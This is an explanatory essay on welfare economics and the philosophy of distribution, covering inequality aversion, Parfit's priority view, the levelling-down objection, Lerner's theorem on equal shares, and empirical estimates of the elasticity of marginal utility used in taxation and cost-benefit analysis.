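Gamma (γ) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality in utility. With a gamma of 0, W is the plain sum. A gamma of 0.5 gives the square-root rule. At 1 the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the sum of the logarithms, which ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash rule does. As gamma grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin. The utilities must be positive, and for any gamma above 0 the ranking depends on where zero utility is set.

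A small gain for someone at utility u gets a weight of u^(−γ). Compare someone at 4 with someone at 16. If gamma is 0.5, a small gain counts twice as much for the person at 4. It counts four times as much if gamma is 1, and sixteen times as much if gamma is 2. For the 120 units, the best division satisfies

b/a = 4^((1−γ)/(1+γ))

With a gamma of 2, A gets about 74 units and B about 46, the reverse of the square-root rule's division, and total utility falls by 9 per cent.

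Gamma is easy to confuse with eta, the rate at which the marginal utility of money falls as income rises. Evidence can bear directly on eta, because it describes how people's lives go at different incomes, whereas gamma is a moral judgement about how much to favour people with low utility. Someone with a gamma of 0 can still want very equal incomes if eta is high.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes a measure of income inequality that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. It uses the same kind of formula as W, with incomes in place of utilities, to find the income that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual unequal incomes. The gap between that figure and the average income is the most income per person worth giving up for equality.

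Suppose two people have incomes of 100 and 400 dollars, and each person's utility is the square root of her income, which makes eta 0.5. Their utilities are 10 and 20. Under the sum rule, this is as good as 225 dollars each, which would give both a utility of 15 and the same total. The average income is 250 dollars, so equal incomes would be worth a loss of up to 25 dollars per person, even though the sum rule includes no aversion to inequality in utility. Under the Nash rule, utilities are multiplied, and their product is the same as if each person had 200 dollars, so the acceptable loss rises to 50 dollars per person.

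Now suppose that utility is the logarithm of income, so that eta is 1. Under the plain sum rule, 200 dollars each is then also exactly as good as 100 and 400. The sum rule with logarithmic utility and the Nash rule with square-root utility rank all distributions of positive incomes the same way. We therefore can't tell from a person's views about income whether she objects to unequal well-being or just thinks that money does less for the rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* makes a similar point about inequality measures that economists derive from the sum rule. These measures reflect only how sharply people's utility curves bend, so the entry says that calling this an ethical approach is a misnomer.

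### Equality or priority?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful handicap. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child a great deal, and moving to the city would help the other child somewhat less. Nagel thought there was an egalitarian case for the city, because moving there would help the child who was worse off.

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two ideas in this. One is that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The other, which he calls the Priority View, is that benefits matter more the worse off their recipient is. Parfit doubts that the handicapped child's claim would be weaker if the child had no healthy sibling. If the claim would be just as strong, the parent's reason is priority rather than equality.

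Parfit compares the Priority View to breathing at high altitude. Climbers find it harder to breathe higher up, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. In the same way, a badly off person has a strong claim because of how badly off she is, whether or not anyone else is doing better.

In Parfit's phrase, utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance", much as resources have diminishing marginal utility. Diminishing marginal utility has exceptions, but on the Priority View a benefit of a given size always matters less if it goes to someone better off.

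The Priority View adds up one term for each person, and each term rises more and more slowly as that person's well-being increases. Any gamma above 0 gives a rule of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a view that depends on how people compare with one another can't be written as such a sum. One such view is total utility minus a fifth of the gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

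Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, thinks that the Priority View is plausible but isn't egalitarian. Suppose some people have a well-being of 10 and others 20, and everyone's well-being then increases a hundredfold. The gap grows from 10 to 1,000. Nothing in the Priority View counts against this change, but Temkin thinks an egalitarian should regard the larger gap as worse in one respect, even if the change is an improvement overall. He objects to undeserved, unchosen inequality because he thinks it is unfair.

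Parfit tests the two ideas on a world whose halves don't know about each other, as before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everybody is at 140. Someone who prefers the second version can't appeal to envy or domination, since the two halves never meet. She could say that inequality is bad in itself, or that what happens to the people at 100 matters more. Priority gives this result only if it is fairly strong, because the average is higher in the unequal world. That world still ranks higher with a gamma of 1, but the equal one ranks higher with a gamma of 2.

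### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is always good in one way, even if nobody benefits. Suppose half the people in a population are blind. On this view, it would be in one way better if the other half lost their sight too. Many people find that absurd, and Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

Parfit treats sharing differently. If all children were born as twins, one sighted and one blind, he is inclined to think it would be right to give each blind twin one of the sighted twin's eyes. The objection is to finding anything good in a loss that helps no one, so it doesn't apply to this policy, which helps the blind twin.

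Most egalitarians care about more than equality, so they agree that it would be wrong to blind anyone. Parfit doesn't think this answers the objection, which concerns whether there is anything good about the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that economists can hardly express this objection in their models, because the models rank outcomes and the objection is to a reason for favouring one. For example, subtracting a fifth of the gap from the total gives 12.8 for a pair at 10 and 4, and 8 for a pair at 4 and 4. That formula rejects levelling down in this case, but it still counts the absence of a gap in the second pair's favour.

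The Priority View avoids the objection because, on this view, equality has no value in itself. So does what Parfit calls Deontic Egalitarianism, the view that unequal treatment is unjust but an unequal state of affairs isn't bad in itself. Someone who holds this view can support reducing inequality only where it helps the people who are worse off. But the view gives less reason to object to inequality that nobody caused. If the wind blows food unequally into people's laps, there may be no injustice to correct.

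Temkin defends the value of equality directly. He thinks the objection gets much of its force from what he calls the Slogan, the claim that one situation can't be worse or better than another if there is nobody for whom it is worse or better. He thinks the Slogan is false. For example, a government might use up natural resources in a way that also changes which people are born later. Those people may have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have been born, but the policy isn't worse for them, since without it they wouldn't exist. If the outcome can still be worse, the Slogan is wrong. Once people give it up, Temkin sees little principled basis for denying that undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair.

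In his later article, Parfit says that the objection never needed the Slogan. He accepts that an outcome might be better in some way without being better for anyone, for instance if people keep their promises. But he can't believe that this is true when everybody becomes equally badly off. He suggests that people who think they value equality may really have been concerned about those who are worse off. Parfit also rejects the idea that inequality is always bad for the people at the bottom. For example, the fact that some people in America were doing better did not make Europeans, who didn't know about it, any worse off.

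If Parfit is right, the objection depends on a judgement about the blind population. Temkin has considered that case and still thinks equality has some value there, and Parfit concedes that this view isn't absurd. The objection therefore gives a good reason for the Priority View only to people who share Parfit's reaction.

### The priority view and risk

The Priority View has its own problem when the decision-maker doesn't know how well off people are. Parfit discusses a case in which Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. Act X would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, and act Y would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. Neither act would have any effect in the other situation, and nobody can ask Tom which he prefers.

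Tom's expected well-being is 50 with X and 50.5 with Y, so Y is better for him on average. But the expected square root of his well-being is about 6.7 with X and 6.4 with Y. If the Priority View adds up square roots, it therefore recommends X, although X is the worse prospect for Tom, the only person the choice affects.

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think this is a mistake. When two people's interests conflict, they would often favour the one who is worse off. But they think a single person can reasonably accept a risk of doing badly in return for a chance of doing well, and someone acting for Tom could justify Y to him on those grounds. They object that defenders of the Priority View ignore the unity of each person's life, just as utilitarians ignore the separateness of different people.

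Parfit replies with a two-person case. Either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the other way round, with equal probability. X raises whoever is at 10 to 20, and Y raises whoever is at 80 to 91. Y again gives both men better prospects. But one of them is certainly badly off and would get nothing from Y, so Parfit thinks X is right, and Otsuka agrees. Parfit adds that Tom's prospects are the same here as in the case without Ted. If Tom has a good complaint about Y here, it is hard to see why he would have none in that case.

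Otsuka answers that Tom and Ted have competing claims, while Tom on his own has no one to compete with. This explains the difference better than Parfit allows. When Tom is alone, he can complain whichever way things go, since if X is chosen and he turns out to be at 80, he misses the larger gain. When Ted is involved, a man at 10 can complain that a benefit went to another man, who is at 80.

Applying the weights to each person's expected well-being instead of to the final results would avoid the problem. Tom then gets Y when he is alone. But since both men expect 50.5 from Y and 50 from X, the same method recommends Y in the case with Ted, where Y leaves someone at 10 to help someone at 80. In these cases, one has to accept either a worse prospect for everybody affected or a worse result for someone who is already badly off.

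Parfit accepts worse prospects, so he must reject a principle much like Harsanyi's unanimity premise. He adds that people who value equality face similar choices. If most other people are at 50, helping Tom when he is at 10 reduces inequality, which gives those who value equality a reason to choose X too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve grant this, and direct their objection at cases that set aside comparisons with other people.

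### Triage and the size of gamma

Every rule with a fixed gamma still ranks two outcomes the same way if everyone's utility in both doubles or halves. Echenique and colleagues question this property because hospitals don't seem to follow it. In normal times doctors often treat the sickest patients first, but many emergency guidelines tell them to save as many lives as possible. New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic, for example, gave ventilators first to the patients they were most likely to save.

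A rule that switches from maximin to the sum rule whenever welfare falls below some threshold can fail to settle which of the two applies. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 10 and 50 per cent, one ventilator would double either patient's chance, and welfare below 40 per cent counts as an emergency. The sum rule gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, which raises the average chance to 55 per cent, so there is no emergency and maximin should apply. Maximin gives it to the weaker patient, whose chance rises to only 20 per cent. Under maximin, welfare is the worst-off patient's chance, so there is an emergency and the sum rule should apply.

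Echenique and colleagues instead let the weight on the worst-off person rise gradually with overall welfare. In their simplest version, welfare v is a mixture of the average and the lowest utility, and v itself is the weight on the lowest:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

Solving for v gives

v = average / (1 + average − lowest)

Suppose two patients could have survival chances of 90 and 30 per cent, or 50 per cent each. The formula gives about 0.46 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so the equal option ranks higher. If all the chances are a fifth as large, the options are 18 and 6 per cent, or 10 per cent each. The formula now gives about 0.11 and 0.10, so the unequal option ranks higher.

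This follows an axiom the economists call increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must remain better when everyone's utility shrinks in the same proportion. They prove that this axiom, together with some more technical ones, leads to rules that take the lowest of a range of weighted averages, where the range of weights never narrows as welfare rises.

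They then apply the simplest version to a hospital in which frail patients have a 10 per cent chance of survival without a ventilator, others have a 50 per cent chance, and a ventilator doubles either chance. Suppose there are 100 patients and 40 ventilators. If 10 patients are frail, the formula ranks treating them first as better, although about 62 people can then expect to survive instead of 66. If 30 are frail, it ranks treating the stronger patients first as better, because starting with the frail would now mean 12 fewer expected survivors rather than 4.

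The hospital example is weaker support for a changing weight than it looks. A fixed weight of 0.4 on the lowest utility would lead to the same decision as the changing weight in each situation, because helping the frail means losing more lives in the second. The formula also gives extra weight only to the lowest utility. If there are more frail patients than ventilators, someone stays at 10 per cent whatever the hospital does, so the formula gives no extra weight to helping any of the frail. A rule with a moderate gamma would still give extra weight to each frail patient.

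Practice varies too. Echenique and colleagues describe how Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 financial crisis. For cases like this, they have a second set of axioms, under which concern for the worst-off grows as society becomes poorer.

They apply the same idea to income. They suggest that two people with 50,000 dollars each may seem better off overall than two with 95,000 and 25,000, while two with 190,000 and 50,000 may seem better off than two with 100,000 each. But income isn't utility, so these judgments may have nothing to do with gamma. If each person's utility were the square root of the amount by which her income exceeded 20,000 dollars, the plain sum rule would produce both rankings.

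## Can anyone tell who gains more from the same resource?

The sum rule gives B 96 of the 120 units because B gets twice as much utility as A from a share of the same size. This is an assumption of the example. Someone dividing real resources would have to find out how much each person gains, and many economists have doubted that anyone could.

### Robbins's denial

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) made the classic case against comparing satisfaction between people in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He was attacking the argument, which Pigou also used, that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that the more a person has of something, the less she values another unit of it. Her choices can support that claim because it concerns how she ranks her own options. But the case for transfers also requires comparing the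 value of a rich man's last pound to him with the value of a poor man's last pound to him, and neither man's choices reveal how the two compare.

Robbins argued that observers can settle a disagreement about one person's preferences, but not one about how two people's satisfactions compare. If they disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 compares with B's from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to get more satisfaction at the margin. A blood test would measure only their blood, and neither A nor B can look into the other's mind.

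Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins thought we could laugh at the visitor or get angry with him, but we couldn't refute him.

Robbins was happy for democracies to assume that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction, much as courts assume that people are equally responsible for what they do. He thought the assumption was convenient and that societies which rejected it would be unstable, and he objected only to calling it science. In a 1938 comment, republished in 1997 as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his differences with another economist "very slender".

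Nevertheless, according to *Values in Economic Science*, the profession began to move in his direction in 1939 with the New Welfare Economics, which did away with comparisons of utility between people. This movement produced the Kaldor-Hicks test, which doesn't require comparing how the winners and losers feel.

### Mistaken or meaningless?

Robbins may have meant that there is no fact about who gains more, or only that nobody can discover it. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects the first claim and thinks people exaggerate the second. He begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People make judgements like this all the time, and Harsanyi tries to explain what makes them true or false.

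People's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experience. Let R stand for all the traits of a person that explain such differences, and A for the resources available to her. Her utility is then

V(A, R)

where V represents psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Nobody knows exactly what V looks like, so people's estimates are often wrong, especially about those from very different backgrounds. But an estimate can only be wrong if there is something for it to be wrong about.

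On this account, the visitor's claim about his caste is a hypothesis about V. To support it, he would have to name a trait that his caste has and others lack, and explain how it multiplies satisfaction by ten. Robbins could reply that this begs the question, because it assumes that people with similar bodies and behaviour have similar feelings. But the belief that other people have feelings at all rests on the same assumption. Someone who hears B scream and infers that B is in pain has gone beyond what introspection can verify, and few people who reject comparisons of utility want to give up that inference too.

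Ng uses an extreme case to argue that the strengths of two people's preferences can be compared. Most people would agree that your preference for being bitten by a harmless ant over being thrown into boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's preference for not being bitten by the ant. Smaller differences are harder to judge, but Ng thinks the difficulty is practical and doesn't make comparison impossible. He adds that without such comparisons an economist couldn't even condemn a policy that made a few selfish rich people slightly richer and almost everyone else much poorer.

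These replies seem to meet the objection where the differences are large, but dividing the 120 units requires finer comparisons. We can know that a starving woman gains more from a meal than a well-fed one without knowing which of two equally hungry women gains more. Harsanyi admits that we may be unable to make some comparisons. For example, he might never be able to tell whether admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are fooling themselves. But he thinks few public decisions depend on cases like that.

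Different rules also need different comparisons. As Harsanyi points out, applying the sum rule requires knowing whether B would gain more than A would lose, but not which of them is better off. Maximin requires knowing who is better off, without having to compare the size of the gain and the loss.

### Lerner's theorem

The economist Abba Lerner, in his 1944 book *The Economics of Control*, turned ignorance about who gains more into an argument for equal shares. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant". It assumes that:

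- The total to be shared is fixed.
- Each person's utility depends only on her own share, and her marginal utility diminishes.
- Every way of matching the possible utility functions to people is equally likely.

Under these assumptions, equal shares give the largest expected total utility. To see why, suppose that there are n people and n utility functions, and the decider doesn't know whose is whose. Each person has a 1/n chance of having each function, so the expected utility of anyone who receives y units is

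(1/n)(U₁(y) + U₂(y) + … + Uₙ(y))

This formula is the same for everybody, and it has diminishing marginal utility because it is an average of functions that all have it. The decider can therefore treat people as if they all had the same utility function, so the sum rule favours equal shares.

Suppose the decider knows that one of A and B is twice as efficient as the other, but has no idea which. If each gets 60 units, total utility is about 23.2 either way. If the decider guesses B and gives B 96 units and A 24, the total is 24.5 if the guess is right and 19.6 if it is wrong, or about 22.0 on average.

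Smaller departures from equality have the same problem. Moving 10 units from A to B raises the total by 0.57 if B is the efficient one and lowers it by 0.73 if A is. The two outcomes are equally likely, but the loss is larger because each additional unit moved is worth more to the person giving it up and less to the person receiving it.

Lerner's theorem only partly answers Robbins. Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, notes that the theorem assumes it makes sense to call one person's satisfaction greater than another's. The theorem therefore helps a decision-maker who thinks there is a fact about who gains more but doesn't know what it is. It doesn't help if there is no such fact, because then there is no total satisfaction to maximise.

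### What happens when the decider learns something

The case for equal shares weakens as soon as the decider has some evidence. If the probability that B is the efficient one is p, the expected total is

(2 − p)√a + (1 + p)√b

and the best division satisfies

b/a = ((1 + p)/(2 − p))²

| Confidence that B is the efficient one | Best division (A, B) | Expected total | Expected total from 60, 60 | Expected total from 24, 96 |
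|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60, 60 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| 70% | 44, 76 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| 90% | 30, 90 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| 100% | 24, 96 | 24.5 | 23.2 | 24.5 |

At 70 per cent confidence, the best division is about 44/76, but it raises the expected total by less than 1 per cent compared with equal shares. A decider who treated the 70 per cent as certainty and chose 24/96 would get a lower expected total than one who ignored the evidence and shared equally. The 24/96 division does better than equal shares only when confidence exceeds about 74 per cent.

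Friedman thought this dependence on ignorance discredited the approach. He argued that people's capacity for satisfaction is a meaningful idea only if it could in principle be measured, so a defender of Lerner has to say what should happen if someone measured it. He imagined a new technique revealing that a hundred Americans were such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total utility meant giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. If utility rises with the square root of income, they would need to be only a hundred times as efficient to justify that gap. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept the result, and concluded that equality is a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction.

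A utilitarian can accept the result and add that nobody has found such people. This is consistent, but her support for equal shares then lasts only as long as the evidence is poor. Anyone who would still want fairly equal shares if such people were found must have some other reason, such as the claims of people who are badly off.

### Does ignorance mean equal odds?

Other critics attacked Lerner's third assumption. The economist Ian Little wrote in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and his fellow economist Johannes Graaff said much the same in 1957 (both quoted in Stewart 2021, *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*). They have a point, since not knowing which of two people is more efficient is different from having reason to think the odds are even.

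Friedman showed that the proof does not need to assume equal odds. He assumed instead that in an unequal society people's incomes are statistically independent of their capacity for satisfaction. If people are sorted into classes by capacity, each class then has the same average income. Everyone within a class has the same utility function, so sharing the class's income equally raises its total utility. Doing this in every class leaves everyone with the same income. But this replaces an assumption about ignorance with one about the world, which may be false. If people who care a lot about money tend to choose better-paid work, income and capacity will be correlated.

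Sen took a different route, which Stewart sets out. He first generalised Lerner's theorem from the sum rule to any welfare function that treats people symmetrically and doesn't favour inequality in utility, such as the sum of the square roots of utility. If two people divide the resource 24/96, the more efficient and the less efficient person each get 96 units in one matching and 24 in the other, an average of 60. Equal shares give both of them 60 for certain. With diminishing marginal utility and a welfare function of this kind, equal shares produce at least as much welfare as the two matchings do on average.

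He then dropped the probabilities. If each person might have any of the utility functions, and none of the functions can fall without limit, equal shares maximize the lowest possible level of social welfare. In the example, equal shares guarantee 23.2, while a 24/96 split guarantees only 19.6. Maximin is applied here to the possible matchings of people to functions, not to the worst-off person, so it can be combined with the sum rule. Thistle (2007), in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, relaxes Lerner's assumptions further and finds that how much a decider must know about who has which function depends on how far utilities can be measured and compared.

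Maximin is far too cautious. Stewart describes a choice with a hundred possible states of the world. One option pays a ten-millionth of a unit in the first state and an astronomical amount in the other 99. Maximin picks the other option, which pays a millionth of a unit in every state.

Stewart therefore represents complete ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities instead of a single one. In the example, the decider would consider every probability from 0 to 1 that B is the efficient one. What she should do then depends on how she handles the range:

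- If she judges each division by its lowest expected total, she must choose 60/60.
- If she judges each by its highest expected total, she must choose 24/96 or 96/24.
- If she may choose any division that is best for at least one of the probabilities, she can give A anything from 24 to 96 units.

Stewart proves that equal shares are acceptable under the first and third methods whenever marginal utility never increases, but not in general under the second. The third method can also permit extreme inequality. Suppose two people share 100 dollars, and one has a utility equal to her money while the other's is the square root of his. Giving her 99.75 dollars and him 25 cents produces a total utility of 100.25, compared with about 57 for equal shares. If the decider mixes up the two people, the total is only about 10. This division is still acceptable under the third method, because it is best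 if the decider is certain to have identified them correctly. Adding an aversion to inequality in utility makes equal shares the only acceptable choice under the first method, but generally not under the third.

So Little and Graaff were right that ignorance alone doesn't require equal shares, but it may still give some support for them. The decider can also get equal odds from a coin instead of deriving them from ignorance. If she wants to divide the units 24/96 but has no reason to favour either person, she can toss a fair coin to decide who gets the 96. The expected total is then 22.0, whichever person is efficient, compared with 23.2 for equal shares. An impartial decider therefore does better with equal shares than with a lottery over unequal ones, even if she refuses to put any probability on who is more efficient.

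### How the choice of scale changes the answer

A decider with excellent information about A and B still needs a common unit for their utilities. One popular solution is to give everyone the same scale, on which having nothing counts as 0 and having everything counts as 1. In the example, this means dividing A's utility by √120 and B's by 2√120, which gives

A's utility = √(a/120)

B's utility = √(b/120)

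The two functions are now identical, so the best division under the sum rule changes from 24/96 to 60/60. Nothing about A or B has changed, but the new scale has removed the difference in efficiency between them.

Other ways of fixing the unit can give other answers. Suppose A's utility is the square root of A's share and B's is proportional to B's share. If having everything counts as 1 for each of them, total utility is largest when A gets 30 units and B gets 90. If each person's first unit counts as 1 instead, it is largest when A gets a quarter of a unit and B gets the rest. Each person's preferences are the same on both scales, so we can't use them to tell which scale is right. We can't use records of people's choices either if they leave out how strongly people care.

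The scale from 0 to 1 can hide important differences in what people gain, even though it looks fair because nobody's utility can count for more than anyone else's. Suppose one dose of a drug would save Ann's life or cure Ben's headache, and the only possible outcomes for each of them are getting the dose and not getting it. Each would gain 1 on this scale, so the sum rule ranks giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Ben equally.

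Someone might instead choose units so that equal gains have equal moral importance, but Sen thinks this leaves the sum rule with very little content. A person who thinks A and B should get 60 units each can double A's numbers, and one who thinks A should get 96 can quadruple them. Each can then say that she is maximising the sum. Sen notes that the same thing can happen less openly when the numbers come from choices that people would make if they were equally likely to be anyone. In either case, somebody who wants to favour a disabled person assigns a higher marginal utility to that person's income. The sum rule then leads to the same division as the moral view used to set the scale, so it can't be used to argue for or against that view.

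The Nash rule doesn't need a common unit of utility, because rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the ranking of allocations. Among the welfare functions with a fixed gamma, only the Nash rule (gamma = 1) has this property. With any other gamma, rescaling one person's utilities changes the weight on that person's term in the sum.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, apply this to games in which each player pursues her own interests. Economists and engineers often measure how much such behaviour loses by dividing the best achievable total utility by the total that the players actually reach. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 1 and the other gets 4. Neither player will cooperate, so they reach a total of 4 when the best is 6, and the ratio is 1.5.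 Tripling the first player's numbers doesn't change how anyone plays, but the total they reach becomes 8. The best total becomes 13, which now comes from only the second player cooperating instead of both, and the ratio rises to 1.625. If the players' utilities are multiplied instead of added, mutual cooperation is best and the ratio is 2.25 on both scales.

Adding a constant to someone's utilities would still change the products, so Shilov and colleagues measure each person's utility as the gain over getting nothing. They draw on earlier proofs that if neither units nor zero points can be compared between people, a few standard conditions lead to multiplying these gains, possibly with more weight on some people's gains.

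Because the Nash rule is unaffected by the units used to measure each person's utility, it is also unaffected by how much each person has at stake. Suppose a lottery decides whether Ann or Ben gets the dose, and Ann's chance of winning is p. Her expected gain is p times the value of her life to her, and Ben's is (1 − p) times the value to him of being rid of his headache. The Nash rule maximizes the product of these gains, which is largest when p is one half, whatever the two values are. It therefore gives Ann and Ben equal chances of getting the dose, even though Ann would die without it and Ben would only still have a headache.

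## How fast the value of money falls, and what redistribution costs

A government can't find out what each of millions of taxpayers gains from an extra dollar, but it can work with averages. If people with the same income get roughly the same benefit from another dollar, the amount of redistribution the sum rule favours depends largely on how fast that benefit shrinks as income rises and how much redistribution reduces output.

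### Eta and the leaky bucket

The first quantity is eta, or η. Economists usually assume that marginal utility at an income of y is proportional to

y^(−η)

so that a 1 per cent rise in income lowers marginal utility by about η per cent. If eta is 0, a dollar does everyone the same amount of good.

Moving a dollar from someone with 100,000 dollars to someone with 10,000 multiplies its utility by 10^η, which is 10 if η is 1, about 20 if η is 1.3, and 100 if η is 2.

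The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is spent on administration, and some is lost because people work less or avoid tax. If eta is 1, a dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income, so transferring it raises total utility as long as more than 10 cents arrives. The table shows how much can be lost before total utility falls.

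| Eta | Largest loss, 100,000 to 10,000 | Largest loss, 20,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 68% | 29% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 95% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 65% |
| 2 | 99% | 75% |

When one person has ten times as much money as another, any eta of 1 or more justifies a very wasteful transfer. The exact value of eta matters more when the richer person has only twice as much.

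These figures are for the first dollar, and the case for moving each further dollar weakens as the gap narrows. Suppose half of every dollar leaks away and eta is 1. Under the sum rule, transfers stop once the richer person has given up 40,000 dollars, which leaves her with 60,000 and the poorer person with 30,000. They stop there because a dollar does twice as much good for the poorer person, but only half of it would arrive. If eta is 1.3, they stop when the two have about 55,000 and 32,000.

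### Asking people how satisfied they are

The most direct way to estimate eta is to ask people how happy or satisfied they are and see how their answers vary with income. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, did this with six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and looked at people aged 30 to 55, whose income in a given year is a fair guide to their usual income. They also controlled for age, sex, education, marital status and employment.

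Eta determines how much satisfaction each doubling of income adds compared with the one before. If eta is 1, going from 40,000 to 80,000 dollars adds as much satisfaction as going from 20,000 to 40,000. If eta is 2, the second doubling adds only half as much. Layard and colleagues found that the value that best fitted people's answers was between 1.19 and 1.34 in every survey. Their combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. At that estimate, the second doubling adds about 84 per cent as much as the first.

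Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, so the economists also compared each person with herself over time, using the German and British surveys, which questioned the same people year after year. Income then had a smaller effect on satisfaction, but the curve still bent in much the same way.

People may also understate differences near the top of a rating scale. When experimenters asked people to rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, the ratings rose more slowly than the lengths did. If people do the same with happiness, the benefit of extra money will seem to fall faster than it really does. The economists found some evidence of this, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only to 1.24. The correction is small because income explains little of the variation in satisfaction. In the German survey, quadrupling someone's income went with a rise in satisfaction of only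 about one point out of ten, so rich and poor people mostly use the same part of the scale.

The study is less informative about very high incomes. The economists left out people whose incomes were unusually high or low for someone with their characteristics, partly because they suspected errors in the data. Using 1.26 to compare a nurse with a billionaire means extending the curve well beyond the incomes used to estimate it.

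The results also don't refute Robbins, who denied that anyone could compare two people's satisfactions. The method assumes that people with the same level of well-being give the same answer on average. The estimates of eta for men and women, age groups and levels of education were all close to 1.26, but that only shows that the value of an extra dollar falls at a similar rate in each group as income rises. If one group got twice as much satisfaction as another from every dollar, both would still have the same eta.

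### Gambles, savings and taxes

Economists can also infer eta from the choices people make about risk. Someone whose marginal utility falls quickly has more to lose from a bad outcome than to gain from a good one, so she should pay more to avoid risk. Suppose a worker has an even chance of earning 50,000 or 100,000 dollars. If her eta is 1, the gamble is worth the same to her as a guaranteed 71,000 or so. If it is 10, she would accept a guaranteed 54,000 instead.

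Estimates based on choices under risk vary widely. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game shows that implied an eta close to 0 and a study of insurance purchases that implied one above 10. It seems unlikely that eta itself differs this much between the two settings. People's choices under risk also reflect how well they understand the odds, how much cash they have available and how much they hate losing. Even without these distortions, such choices would reveal von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and Sen denied that those must measure well-being.

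People's choices about when to spend give another estimate of how fast marginal utility falls. If it falls quickly, people prefer to spend similar amounts each year, so they postpone little of their spending when interest rates rise.

A third method starts from the tax system. It assumes that governments set taxes so that everybody gives up the same amount of utility, and asks which eta would make the actual rates do that. The answer is

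η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

where the marginal rate is the tax on the last dollar earned and the average rate is the share of all income that goes in tax. If someone pays 40 per cent on her last dollar and 30 per cent overall, eta is about 1.4. A flat tax, with equal marginal and average rates, implies an eta of 1.

Freeman and Groom (2026) bring together British estimates from these methods in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK finance ministry, HM Treasury.

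| Evidence | Estimate of eta | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | People may use the scale differently |
| Current tax rates | 1.52 | Taxes reflect politics and incentives as well as sacrifice |
| Tax rates, 1949–2010 | About 1.57 | As above, and tax institutions changed |
| Spending over time | 1.58 | Some people can't borrow, and expectations vary |
| Insurance purchases | 2.19 | Purchases also reflect cash constraints and mistakes |

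An earlier study by Groom and David Maddison pooled the British estimates and got 1.53, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. The differences between methods were small enough that they could be due to chance, but this is only limited support for a single value because some of the estimates are imprecise. In Layard and colleagues' analysis, for example, the confidence interval for Britain ran from 0.97 to 1.62.

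The methods probably give different estimates mainly because they measure different things. Satisfaction surveys come closest to measuring the well-being that the sum rule adds up, while insurance purchases show how people handle risks to themselves. Tax rates reflect political decisions, which may already include some concern for people who are badly off, beyond the effect of money on their lives. If so, the tax estimate mixes eta with gamma, the aversion to inequality in utility itself.

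The tax method also can't show whether taxes are fair, because it assumes that existing rates impose equal sacrifices. A country with flatter taxes would therefore appear to have a lower eta, and so less reason to redistribute. Edgeworth, who wanted taxes to impose the smallest total sacrifice, would have rejected the assumption of equal sacrifice.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Freeman and Groom report a survey in which experts recommended 1.35 on average, with a median of 1. In their own survey the median was again 1, but it was 1.4 among the respondents they classed as experts. They recommend 1.25, partly because they give less weight to private choices about risk and saving than to evidence on how people should share resources.

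For redistribution between rich and poor, this range is fairly narrow. A dollar does about 18 times as much good for someone with 10,000 dollars as for someone with 100,000 if eta is 1.25, and about 34 times as much if eta is 1.53. A government that adopted either figure would reject the transfer only if it thought nearly all of the money would be lost along the way.

### Weights in cost-benefit analysis

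Governments use eta when they decide whether a road or a regulation is worth its cost. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses in money, as the wealth rule does. Distributional weights bring it closer to the sum rule by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. In the earlier case of two patients and one drug, the rich patient bid more, but he has 100 times as much money as the poor patient. If eta is 1, each of her dollars counts 100 times as much as each of his, and she gets the drug.

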